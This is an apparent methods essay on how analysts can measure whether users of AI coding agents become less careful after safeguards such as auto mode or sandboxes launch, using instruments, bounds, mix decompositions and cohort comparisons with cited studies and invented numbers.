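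### A changed default as an instrument

Many more people take part in a program when they are enrolled by default. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2017), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, worked with a Sacramento electricity company that was testing higher prices at peak times. About 20 percent of customers joined when the company invited them, but over 95 percent stayed when it enrolled them automatically and let them leave.

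A default can therefore serve as an instrument, which is something that changes who uses the safeguard and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose that a new default raises use from 30 to 80 percent. The irreversible share of tasks rises by 0.10 percentage points more than in a comparison group whose default stayed the same (all invented numbers). Out of every 100 users, 30 would have used the safeguard anyway, 20 refuse it under either default, and 50 use it only because of the change. If the new default affected nobody else, those 50 must account for the whole rise:

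$$\text{effect among those moved} = \frac{\text{change in outcome}}{\text{change in use}} = \frac{0.10}{0.80-0.30} = 0.20 \text{ points}$$

If 1 percent of these users' tasks would otherwise have been irreversible, and they delegate the same number of tasks, *k* is 1.2 for them.

The calculation depends on three assumptions besides a real change in use. The first is that the two groups have parallel trends, which is likely only if the company assigns the new default at random.

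Second, the new default and its announcement must affect behaviour only by changing who uses the safeguard. This could easily fail, because an announcement with reassuring test results may embolden people who already had the safeguard on. Fowlie and colleagues note that people may also take a default as a recommendation. If the publicity raised everyone's irreversible share by 0.04 points, use of the safeguard would explain only 0.06 of the 0.10, and the true effect would be 0.12 points instead of 0.20. The bias can also go the other way. Cohen and Einav, who used seat belt laws as instruments, considered whether the safety campaigns that came with the laws might have made drivers more attentive, which would hide risk compensation.

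Third, the change must not lead anyone to stop using the safeguard. *Randomization-based confidence sets for the local average treatment effect* (2024) writes this condition, called monotonicity, as

$$d_i(1) \ge d_i(0)$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 if user *i* uses the safeguard and 0 if not. The number in brackets is 1 under the new default and 0 under the old one. With auto mode, an administrator who dislikes the new default could turn the feature off for a whole team, including colleagues who had chosen to use it.

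Companies sometimes create instrumental variables by accident. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that were already GitHub customers when GitHub launched its Copilot coding assistant for businesses. Firms find it easier to buy a new product during a scheduled contract review, and these firms had fixed their review dates before Copilot existed. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Their technical hiring was also lower, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut it by 29 percent among firms that adopted because of the review.

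Early adopters had been hiring more even before Copilot, so comparing adopters with other firms would have misled Raymond and Dillon. They also checked that contract reviews before the launch had no effect on technical hiring. An analyst could use contract reviews to study an agent safeguard that needs company approval, but a firm might buy more licences or a stronger model at the same review, which would break the second assumption.

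### Whose behaviour the instrument measures

The 0.20 points apply only to the 50 users in every 100 whose use of the safeguard changed with the default. The 30 enthusiasts used the safeguard under both defaults and the 20 refusers used it under neither, so changing the default doesn't show how either group responds to the safeguard. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that an instrument can't recover the average effect across everyone without strong further assumptions.

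People who choose a change can respond to it much more strongly than people who receive it by default. In Sacramento, customers who chose the new electricity prices cut their consumption by 0.664 kilowatt-hours per peak hour on the days with the highest prices, while those who joined only because of the default cut theirs by 0.233. Users who choose an agent safeguard might also respond more strongly, perhaps because they want to hand over riskier work, or they might respond less because they are more careful.

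Fowlie and colleagues could separate customers who opt in from those who accept new prices only by default, because the company had randomly assigned some customers to get no offer, some to get an invitation and some to start on the new prices. Comparing the first two groups gave the effect on people who opt in, and comparing the last two gave the effect on people who accept only by default. A company could test a safeguard in the same way, but it still wouldn't learn how people who refuse the safeguard would respond to it, because they never use it.

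### Each user's own before and after

If nothing outside the user's control affects adoption, an analyst can compare each person's behaviour before and after they turn on the safeguard. This removes the effect of stable differences between people. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools, using 113 developers who never adopted them to account for changes over time.

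Users may still adopt the safeguard in a particular week because of something that would have raised their risk anyway, such as starting a large project. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of Claude Code adoption, found no effect when it used false adoption dates a year before the real ones, and its estimates barely changed after accounting for projects' earlier activity. It still concludes that ruling out selection would require an outside cause of adoption, such as a regional rollout or a price change.

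An analyst can at least check what the user delegates after the project ends. If the user keeps the safeguard on but goes back to delegating the same work as before the project, the project explains the change better than a lasting feeling of safety does.

### Matching

In matching, the analyst pairs each adopter with a non-adopter who is similar in characteristics such as past requests for irreversible actions, type of work and experience with the agent. This is useful when the logs have no record of adopters before they got the safeguard, but the analyst then has to match on characteristics the safeguard couldn't have changed. The main weakness is that users with identical records can still differ in how careful they are.

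In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied software projects that adopted coding agents without having used AI tools before. They compared projects with saved instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, to projects without them. Code complexity rose by 27 percent in projects with instructions and 53 percent in the others. The instructions may have helped, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn that teams that write them may also be more disciplined in general. Matching projects on programming language and past activity wouldn't remove that difference.

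### Bounds

When none of these methods is convincing, an analyst can report the range of effects that the data allow. Suppose 40 percent of users adopt a safeguard. In a given month, 30 percent of adopters and 20 percent of the others request at least one irreversible action (again, invented numbers). Nobody observes how many adopters would have done so without the safeguard, or how many of the others would have done so with it, so each of these shares could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

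If everyone had the safeguard, the share of users making such a request would be between 12 and 72 percent. If nobody had it, the share would be between 12 and 52 percent. The average effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of 60. This range doesn't depend on any assumption about why people adopted the safeguard, but it is too wide to be useful.

Knowing the direction of selection considerably narrows the range of possible effects. If adopters would have been at least as likely as other users to make irreversible requests, both with the safeguard and without it, then the safeguard added at most the observed gap of 10 points on average. If adopters would have been more cautious in both situations, it added at least 10 points on average. Records from before the safeguard existed can suggest which case is more likely, but they can't show how each group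 would behave with it.

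## Model upgrades that arrive at the same time

Companies often release a new model within weeks of a new safeguard, and users respond to both. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so people check its work less and hand over harder tasks. Risk compensation produces the same changes, so an analyst who attributes all of them to the safeguard will overestimate how much risk compensation reduces the safeguard's benefit.

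It can be reasonable to check a better model less. In a hypothetical example, the old model attempts 10 dangerous actions a month and the user catches 30 percent of them, so 7 get through. The new model attempts 4 and the user catches only 15 percent, so 3.4 get through. The user is half as careful, but harm has also fallen by about half, and the safeguard introduced at the same time as the new model caused neither change.

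People also give different models different work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73 percent of developers match the model to the difficulty of the task, while 27 percent usually keep the default. Comparing a user's tasks on a new model with the same user's tasks on an old one may therefore mean comparing hard work with easy work.

### The same request, different tool calls

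A new model changes the log even when the request is identical. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared coding agents on the same 110 programming tasks, with repeated runs of each.

| Change | Tool calls per task before | Tool calls per task after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
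| GPT-5.5, medium to extra-high reasoning effort | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, low to extra-high effort | 31.3 | 54.4 |

Suppose every task ends with one irreversible action. The irreversible share of tool calls would rise from 4.1 to 7.8 percent with the GPT upgrade and fall from 3.0 to 2.1 percent with the Claude upgrade. A safeguard launched on the same day would seem to make GPT users more reckless and Claude users more cautious, unless the analyst measured irreversible actions per task instead.

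An upgrade can also change how a model edits files. GPT-5.4 made 55.1 percent of its edits by running Python scripts, compared with 72.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a product's checkpoints cover only its own editing tool, this upgrade would leave more edits unprotected, and damage outside the checkpoints could rise even if users were just as careful as before. The problem is smaller where models mostly use the product's own tool. Opus 4.7 used that tool for 92.4 percent of its edits in Claude Code, compared with 37.0 percent in a general-purpose setup.

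### Few quiet weeks

Studying a period with no model releases would avoid this problem, but such periods are short. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently. Earlier that year, Google had released four smaller models in about 15 weeks, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Products that offer models from several companies have even shorter periods without a release. By November, Cursor's ranking of models included all four Gemini 4 models, as well as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

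Users' responses also lag behind releases. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026. Developers first used better models to do more work of similar complexity, then moved to more complex tasks after 4 to 6 weeks. If a new model came out every two or three weeks, it would arrive before users had fully responded to the last one.

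Anthropic announced auto mode's new default two weeks after releasing Opus 5, and promoted auto mode as a way to leave models such as Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* dates the release to 24 July 2026 and calls Opus 5 Anthropic's fourth model in under two months. The release therefore falls within the short pre-launch period available for comparing Team and Enterprise customers. If Enterprise customers adopted Opus 5 more slowly, the two groups' behaviour could diverge in August even if the new default had no effect.

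The effects of better models and new safeguards can be hard to separate, as in Cursor's data. In the study Melas-Kyriazi describes, messages about highly complex work grew by 68 percent, compared with 22 percent for simple work, and most of the growth in complex work came in the last six weeks. The study's explanation is better models, including Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities*, 2025). But Cursor was also introducing a sandbox. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 18 February 2026) describes a rollout over the previous three months, after which a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. Developers may have taken on harder work because the models had improved, because the sandbox made them feel safer, or both.

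A sudden change isn't necessarily easier to explain. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 to about 40 percent in a month, and notes that the jump coincided with the releases of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The Next Web (2026) reported the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so daily data would show whether any of the rise came too early for that model to have caused it.

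### Longer turns without jumps

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic argued that better models only partly explained why the longest Claude Code turns were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic reasoned that if model capability were the only cause, the 99.9th percentile should have jumped with each release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggested that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also mattered.

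Smooth growth is evidence against the simple explanation that each new model immediately lengthens turns. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread a jump over a week, but the jump would still be visible in a three-month trend.

Gradual uptake could hide the effect of model upgrades. Suppose two models come out seven weeks apart, and each eventually makes the longest turns 10 minutes longer. If users take seven weeks to switch to each model and discover what it can do, and their use grows evenly, the length of the longest turns will rise by about 1.4 minutes a week for 14 weeks. It will go from 25 to 45 minutes without a jump, even though better models caused the entire increase.

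A stronger test would be to follow users who stayed on one model version. If their turns kept getting longer months after they adopted it, neither a new model nor slow uptake would be a likely cause. The increase could still come from trust, harder tasks or changes to the product. Turn length is also a poor measure of risk, because an agent can spend 45 minutes running harmless tests.

The figures for Anthropic's own staff are similarly ambiguous. Staff interventions fell by 39 percent, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that users were granting more autonomy and needed to intervene less often. Better performance could explain all of the fall or only part of it, depending on the starting success rate, which Anthropic did not give. If success rose from 30 to 60 percent, failures fell by 43 percent, and people who intervened only after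 failures would have intervened 43 percent less. If it rose from 10 to 20 percent, failures fell by only 11 percent. The comparison is rough because Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the intervention figure covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks.

### Randomising the model and the safeguard

The best way to separate the effects of the new model and the safeguard is to assign both at random. Half the users get the new model, and half of each model group get the safeguard. In the invented example below, the outcome is the share of requests that would lead to an irreversible action.

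| | No safeguard | Safeguard | Effect of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.5 points |
| New model | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5 points |
| Effect of the new model | +1.0 point | +2.0 points | |

A company that launched both together would see a rise of 2.5 points, from 5.0 to 7.5 percent. The safeguard alone accounts for 0.5 points and the model alone for 1.0. The remaining point is the interaction, the extra change that occurs only when users have both:

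$$\text{interaction} = (7.5 - 6.0) - (5.5 - 5.0) = 1.0$$

The effects of the model upgrade and the safeguard could plausibly interact, because a user might leave an agent alone for hours only if the model can do the work and the safeguard makes leaving it feel safe. Anthropic encourages this combination by promoting auto mode with Opus 5.

Because of the interaction, *k* also depends on the model. If the number of requests stays the same, *k* is 5.5/5.0, or 1.10, with the old model and 7.5/6.0, or 1.25, with the new one. The simple before-and-after comparison would give 1.50. For a safeguard that would leave 40 percent of harm if behaviour did not change, the offset fractions are about 0.07, 0.17 and 0.33 respectively. The relevant estimate for users who will keep the new model is 0.17.

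Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many users as measuring an average safeguard effect of the same size. A company that doesn't want to keep anyone on the old model can give everybody the new one and randomise only the safeguard. This design correctly estimates the 1.5-point effect, because both groups have the same model, but it can't show whether the effect was smaller with the old one.

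The experiment will be weaker if users can choose their own model. If many people assigned to the old model switch to the new one for hard tasks, the two groups become more alike. The analyst should still compare users by the model they were assigned.

### Pinned versions

Without random assignment, an analyst can study users who have pinned their agent to one model version, because their model stays the same when the safeguard launches. But these users may be unusually cautious or run automated jobs that nobody watches, so they may respond to it differently from other users.

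Pinning the model doesn't hold the rest of the agent constant. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. The releases differed in their harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls without solving significantly more tasks. The five agents surveyed in the paper averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and some updates install automatically. The log should therefore record the harness version and effort setting for each session, as well as the model.

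Occasionally a model becomes unavailable while everything else stays the same. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied a US export-control directive that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Among 297 developers who had used it, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3 to 0.9 percent, and most switched to Opus 4.8. Compared with developers who had never used Fable 5, their rate of merging pull requests within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access (95 percent interval −1.4 to 4.3).

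The merge rate is a weak measure of care, because authors merged 95 percent of the sampled pull requests themselves and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. But the dates of the model's suspension and return could help in a study of risk compensation. If users with an unchanged safeguard became more cautious when they lost the stronger model and bolder when it returned, at least part of their earlier boldness would be due to the model. However, Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, which is hardly long enough for users to form a habit.

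### Different launch dates across products

A company may release a model in all its products at once but add the safeguard to each at a different time. If behaviour changes in all products when the model is released, the model is the likely cause, but if it changes in each product only when the safeguard is added, the safeguard is more likely.

An analyst studying auto mode could look for a change in requests in August, when Claude Code's default changed, and again in late October, when most other Claude apps were due to follow. The October launch is hard to compare with the August one because newer Claude models had appeared by November and people use the other apps for different work. Cursor's sandbox might offer a closer comparison if it reached macOS, Linux and Windows on different dates, since developers on all three presumably got new models at about the same time.

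### Replaying fixed requests

Replay measures how much of a change in the log comes from the model itself. The analyst takes a sample of requests from before the launch, restores the files to their original state, and runs each request several times on the old and new models. The harness, effort setting and permission rules stay the same, and emails and payments go to dummy services. Because the requests are identical, any consistent difference comes from the model rather than from a change in what users ask for.

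In Badertdinov and Golubev's similar comparison, tool calls per task rose by 43 percent from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If a company's logs showed a 60 percent rise (an invented figure) after the same upgrade, and its own replay of old requests also gave 43 percent, the remaining factor would be 1.60/1.43, or about 1.12. That extra 12 percent could come from harder requests or other changes in how people used the agent, but not from the model's behavior on the old requests.

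Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent can take different routes through a task. Badertdinov and Golubev compared separate halves of each agent's own runs. The number of actions differed significantly in 6.3 percent of comparisons, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. A company can run the same check before trusting its replay.

A replay can't reproduce the user's side of a long conversation. If the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, the log won't contain an answer. Old requests also reflect what people thought the old model could do, so they may leave out harder work, where the difference between models may be larger. Replaying a sample of requests from after the launch on both models would show whether the difference is larger on those requests.

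### Adjusting for observed error rates

The safeguard can change a user's observed error rate through the behaviour the analyst wants to measure. Adding that rate to the regression, so that the analysis compares people whose agents perform equally well, can therefore bias the estimate.

Suppose the agent fails on 5 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and the safeguard leads users to raise the share of hard tasks from 30 to 40 percent. Their failure rate rises from 9.5 to 11 percent, although the model hasn't changed. An analyst who compares only users with the same failure rate is comparing users with the same share of hard tasks, and so won't see the safeguard's 10-point effect. In real data, failure rates also depend on other things, so this comparison would probably hide only part of the effect.

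Less careful checking distorts the recorded error rate in the other direction, by lowering it. If an agent makes 100 mistakes and its user notices 40, the log may show 40 errors. If the user then relaxes and notices only 20 of the next 100, the agent will appear to have improved, and the adjustment will count the drop in checking as a reasonable response to a better model.

Error rates from replayed requests avoid both problems, because users' current behaviour can't affect them. But they are useful only if some users have the old model while others have the new one. If everyone switches on the day the safeguard launches, the model's error rate and the safeguard change at the same time, and no adjustment can separate their effects.

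## Changing users, changing tasks and growing experience

A product's averages can change when its mix of users changes, even if the model and each user's behavior stay the same. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, newcomers to Claude Code auto-approved about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions auto-approved more than 40 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all sessions come from newcomers with a 20 percent auto-approve rate and half from experienced users with a 40 percent rate. The overall rate is then 30 percent. If a wave of sign-ups raises the newcomers' share of sessions to 70 percent, the overall rate falls to 26 percent. An analyst who had launched a safeguard at the same time might wrongly conclude that it had made users more careful.

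Rapid growth in users can shift usage statistics even when existing users don't change their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest turns, which had been lengthening for months, became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two likely reasons, a larger and more varied set of users and a return from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers double the number of turns without adding any that long, the share falls to one in two thousand even though the original users are just as ambitious as before. Growth can also hide a real change. The median turn length barely moved, which could mean that nobody's habits changed or that inexperienced newcomers offset growing trust among existing users.

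### Splitting a change into mix and behaviour

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a change in two. Yamada (2026), in *Decomposing Wage Stagnation*, uses it to study wages in Japan, where the shrinking share of prime-age men, the best-paid group, pulled down the average. For an agent, the formula is

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{r}_g \, \Delta w_g}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \bar{w}_g \, \Delta r_g}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

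*R* is the overall rate, $r_g$ is the rate in group *g*, and $w_g$ is that group's share of sessions. Δ means the change between two periods, and a bar means the average across them. In the example above, the mix term is 20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2, or −4 points, and the behaviour term is zero.

Now suppose that both groups also become bolder:

| | Share of sessions before | Auto-approve rate before | Share of sessions after | Auto-approve rate after |
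|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50% | 20% | 70% | 24% |
| Experienced users | 50% | 40% | 30% | 48% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 100% | 31.2% |

The overall rate rises by only 1.2 points because the mix term (−4.4) offsets most of the behaviour term (+5.6). A chart of the total would look almost flat, even though both groups auto-approved a fifth more often.

Some analysts keep a third term for the interaction between the two changes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) did this in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* to explain why US job adverts came to contain fewer tasks that AI could do. From the third quarter of 2023, 52 percent of the fall came from firms advertising different jobs, 39.5 percent from new content in comparable jobs, and 8.5 percent from the interaction. In the table above, the three terms would be −4, +6 and −0.8 points. Kitagawa's version splits the interaction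 equally between the other two terms.

Because *k* is a ratio, a multiplicative version is more convenient for estimating it. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, describes how to write the ratio of two overall rates as a behaviour factor times a mix factor.

The same method works for tasks, whose mix has also changed quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14 to 21 percent. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 percent.

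Suppose that 2 percent of fixing sessions, 10 percent of operating sessions and 4 percent of all others include an irreversible action (these rates are invented). If these rates stayed the same, the new mix of tasks would raise the overall share from 4.2 to 4.9 percent, a factor of 1.17. If the actual share in April were 5.6 percent, the total increase would be a factor of 1.34. The remaining factor of about 1.15 would come from riskier requests within each kind of task.

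### Limits of reweighting

An analyst can also reweight the later sessions to match the earlier mix. Like the decomposition, this removes only differences between the groups the analyst has defined, not changes within them. In the Anthropic study, the estimated freelance-market price of a typical fixing session rose by 32 percent in the same seven months, so sessions with the same label probably contained different work.

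The mix of new users also changes over time. Management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing occupations outside software in that study, so someone with ten sessions in April was less likely to be a programmer than someone with ten sessions in October. Dividing users into finer groups helps until the groups contain too few people. Some groups don't exist in both periods, since nobody can have a year's experience of a six-month-old product. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) provides a version of difference-in-differences for groups whose make-up shifts between periods, but it can't adjust for characteristics that nobody recorded.

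### When the safeguard changes the mix

Adjusting for the mix of tasks can remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If a sandbox leads people to deploy software with an agent they had used only to fix bugs, that change in tasks is itself risk compensation. A safeguard may also attract new users. Their harm adds to the total but doesn't belong in the offset fraction, because nobody has become less careful.

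The best solution is to report the results with and without the adjustment. In this invented example, the existing users would have attempted 100 dangerous actions a month without the safeguard.

| What the estimate includes | Dangerous actions a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users, with their task mix held constant | 105 | 1.05 |
| Existing users, whatever they delegate | 120 | 1.20 |
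| Existing users and people who joined because of the safeguard | 150 | 1.50 |

The value of *k* for the offset fraction is 1.20. Comparing it with 1.05 shows that most of the response came from users choosing different kinds of task. The 1.50 measures how much danger the company's classifier now has to handle. A randomised held-out group can provide the first two figures but not the third, because it has no counterpart for people who joined only because the safeguard existed.

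An analyst can still reweight by users' experience or occupation from before anyone knew about the safeguard without hiding any of the response.

### Experience and supervision

Studying the same people throughout keeps the mix of users constant, but those people gain experience. Experienced Claude Code users both auto-approved and interrupted more, which Anthropic interpreted as a change in supervision style rather than neglect. There was a similar pattern by task on the company's public API, where some human involvement was apparent in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

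Longer turns could explain the extra interruptions. If a user is equally likely to interrupt at any action, 84 percent more actions per turn would be enough to raise the share of turns interrupted from 5 to about 9 percent, as observed. A difference of that size is plausible, since in the June study each prompt from people Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at their task set off about 5 actions, compared with 12 for experts. But expertise in a task differs from experience with the agent, so analysts should calculate interruptions per action directly.

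Experienced users may also have good reason to check less. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, their success rate was about 5 percentage points higher, or about 4 after adjusting for the task, the model and other differences. Practice could explain the gap, but it could also arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. Success on a task also doesn't mean that the agent attempted fewer dangerous actions.

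### Four hundred code reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for neglect among people who review agents' code. They followed 400 reviewers on GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by agents, and the median reviewer had done 17 reviews. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews. The median delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' records to 0.79 in the last tenth.

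The study didn't involve a new safeguard, so none of this is an offset. But if a company had launched one halfway through, a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a rise of almost 7 points in approvals that the safeguard didn't cause.

In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many uneventful reviews, much as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely.

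That argument has a weakness, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Suppose that approvals contain 0.3 comments on average and other reviews contain 1.3 (invented numbers). Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. That rise alone would reduce comments by 14 percent, about two-thirds of the observed fall, so better code could explain much of the fall.

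The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and all four main agents received updates in 2025. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same, but an agent's code can improve without getting shorter. Later bug reports would help, because if approved changes caused more faults in the second half while the agents were improving, reviewers had probably become careless.

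Workload may also have contributed to the rise. The delay between the opening of a pull request and its review is probably mostly time spent in a queue, and people with long queues may skim. But longer delays had almost no correlation with approval (0.08), so workload is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### A month with partial automation

Video can show inattention more directly. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues filmed 29 people who each drove a borrowed Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist feature controls the speed and keeps the car in its lane, but drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over. Pilot Assist is mainly a comfort feature, so the study is more about reliance on automation than about a safeguard. The table shows the percentage of driving time that drivers spent on distracting activities such as handling a phone or eating.

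| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, so a two-week trial might have suggested that it made them more attentive. But the percentages come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total in the second half, so 24.7 percent is about nine minutes.

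The size of the effect also depends on which conditions are compared. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a news release from the US insurance institute that ran the study with MIT, covers the first group of Volvo drivers. The corrected release reports that these drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 paper, an odds ratio of 17.4 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the second half. The odds ratio comparing the second half with the first, both with Pilot Assist, is 9.55, with a 95 percent interval from 2.73 to 33.4.

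Group C was highly distracted from the start. Its members took part after two software updates, received training that emphasised the benefits of the automation, and joined under different recruitment rules. Reagan and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered. A company has the same difficulty when it compares users who started using its product in different months.

### Account age, date and joining date

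An analyst might hope to estimate separately how behaviour depends on a user's time with the product, on the calendar date and on when the user joined. The data can't fully separate them, because each is determined by the other two:

$$\text{account age} = \text{date} - \text{joining date}$$

The invented auto-approve rates below show the problem.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
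| Joined in January | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| Joined in February | | 20% | 22% |
| Joined in March | | | 20% |

Each month of experience may add 2 points to a user's rate. It's also possible that experience has no effect, news about better agents adds 2 points to everyone's rate each month, and each month's newcomers are naturally 2 points more cautious than the previous month's. Both explanations fit every cell exactly, so a larger sample wouldn't help to choose between them.

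*Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) analyses the same problem in surveys that interview people repeatedly, where earlier interviews can change later answers. If new people join in every period and the survey follows them for long enough, an analyst can estimate the curvature of the experience effect but not its linear part. The analyst could therefore learn that trust grows faster in the first month than in the sixth, but not how much it grows in total.

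A regression with user and week effects, as in difference-in-differences, absorbs the straight-line part of the experience curve, so only the curve's bends can bias the estimated effect of a safeguard. Okubo shows that adding a separate term for each account age removes that bias, unless everyone gets the safeguard at the same age. For example, if a product unlocks auto-approve on each user's thirtieth day, ordinary learning in the first weeks can look like a difference in trends before launch. The analyst would then need an experience curve from people who never got the feature.

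Counting sessions instead of months doesn't entirely solve the problem. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each reviewer and concluded that approvals rose with the number of reviews, not with the date. But for someone who does one review a week, the two increase together. The regressions can separate them only when a reviewer's pace varies, and people may review faster for reasons that also affect their approvals, such as a deadline. The individual estimates must also be very noisy, because the median reviewer did 17 reviews.

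### Equal experience before and after launch

Comparing users at the same account age removes the effect of experience from a safeguard's estimated effect. In this invented example, a safeguard launches at the start of September, and the outcome is the share of tasks that include an irreversible action.

| Month of use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in April (all months before launch) | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
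| Joined in July (months 3 and 4 after launch) | 4.2% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The July group's average rises by 1.9 points after launch. But the April group shows that risk grows with experience anyway, and the July group was already 0.2 points higher in its first two months. Subtracting that 0.2-point gap from the later differences between the groups leaves effects of 0.6 and 0.8 points, or 0.7 on average.

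This still assumes that nothing else happened in September and that the two groups would have learned at the same rate. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an event on a given date can be separated from differences between joining groups if the event affects some people and not others. The best comparison is therefore between people who joined in the same week, one group with the safeguard and one held out, because their account age, joining date and calendar date are all equal.

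Joining dates are especially important because Claude Code's default changed. Individual and Team users who joined after 14 August 2026 normally started in auto mode, so some may never have got into the habit of reviewing commands. Anthropic's February curve is a poor guide to how these newer users would have behaved, because it comes from people who started with manual approval.

Recent users can also look safer because their harms have had less time to surface. Yin and colleagues trained models on mortgage records in which many eventual defaults had not yet happened. The models' predicted default rates for the six most recent years of loans were typically 59 to 66 percent too low. A simple correction divides the harms found so far by the share that normally surfaces in that time. If 12 faults have appeared after a month, and 60 percent usually appear by then, the estimated total is 20.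 But users who check less may take longer to find faults. If only 40 percent of their faults had surfaced, the true total would be 30, so the correction would hide part of the harm caused by risk compensation.

### Users who leave

An experience curve can rise even if nobody gains trust. Anthropic's February curve includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Suppose, using invented figures, that one newcomer in ten auto-approves 40 percent of sessions from the first day and the rest auto-approve 18 percent. The average for newcomers is then about 20 percent. If only that tenth reaches 750 sessions, the curve rises to 40 percent even though nobody's behavior has changed. Plotting the auto-approval rate in the early sessions of people who later reached 750 would show how much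 of the rise this explains.

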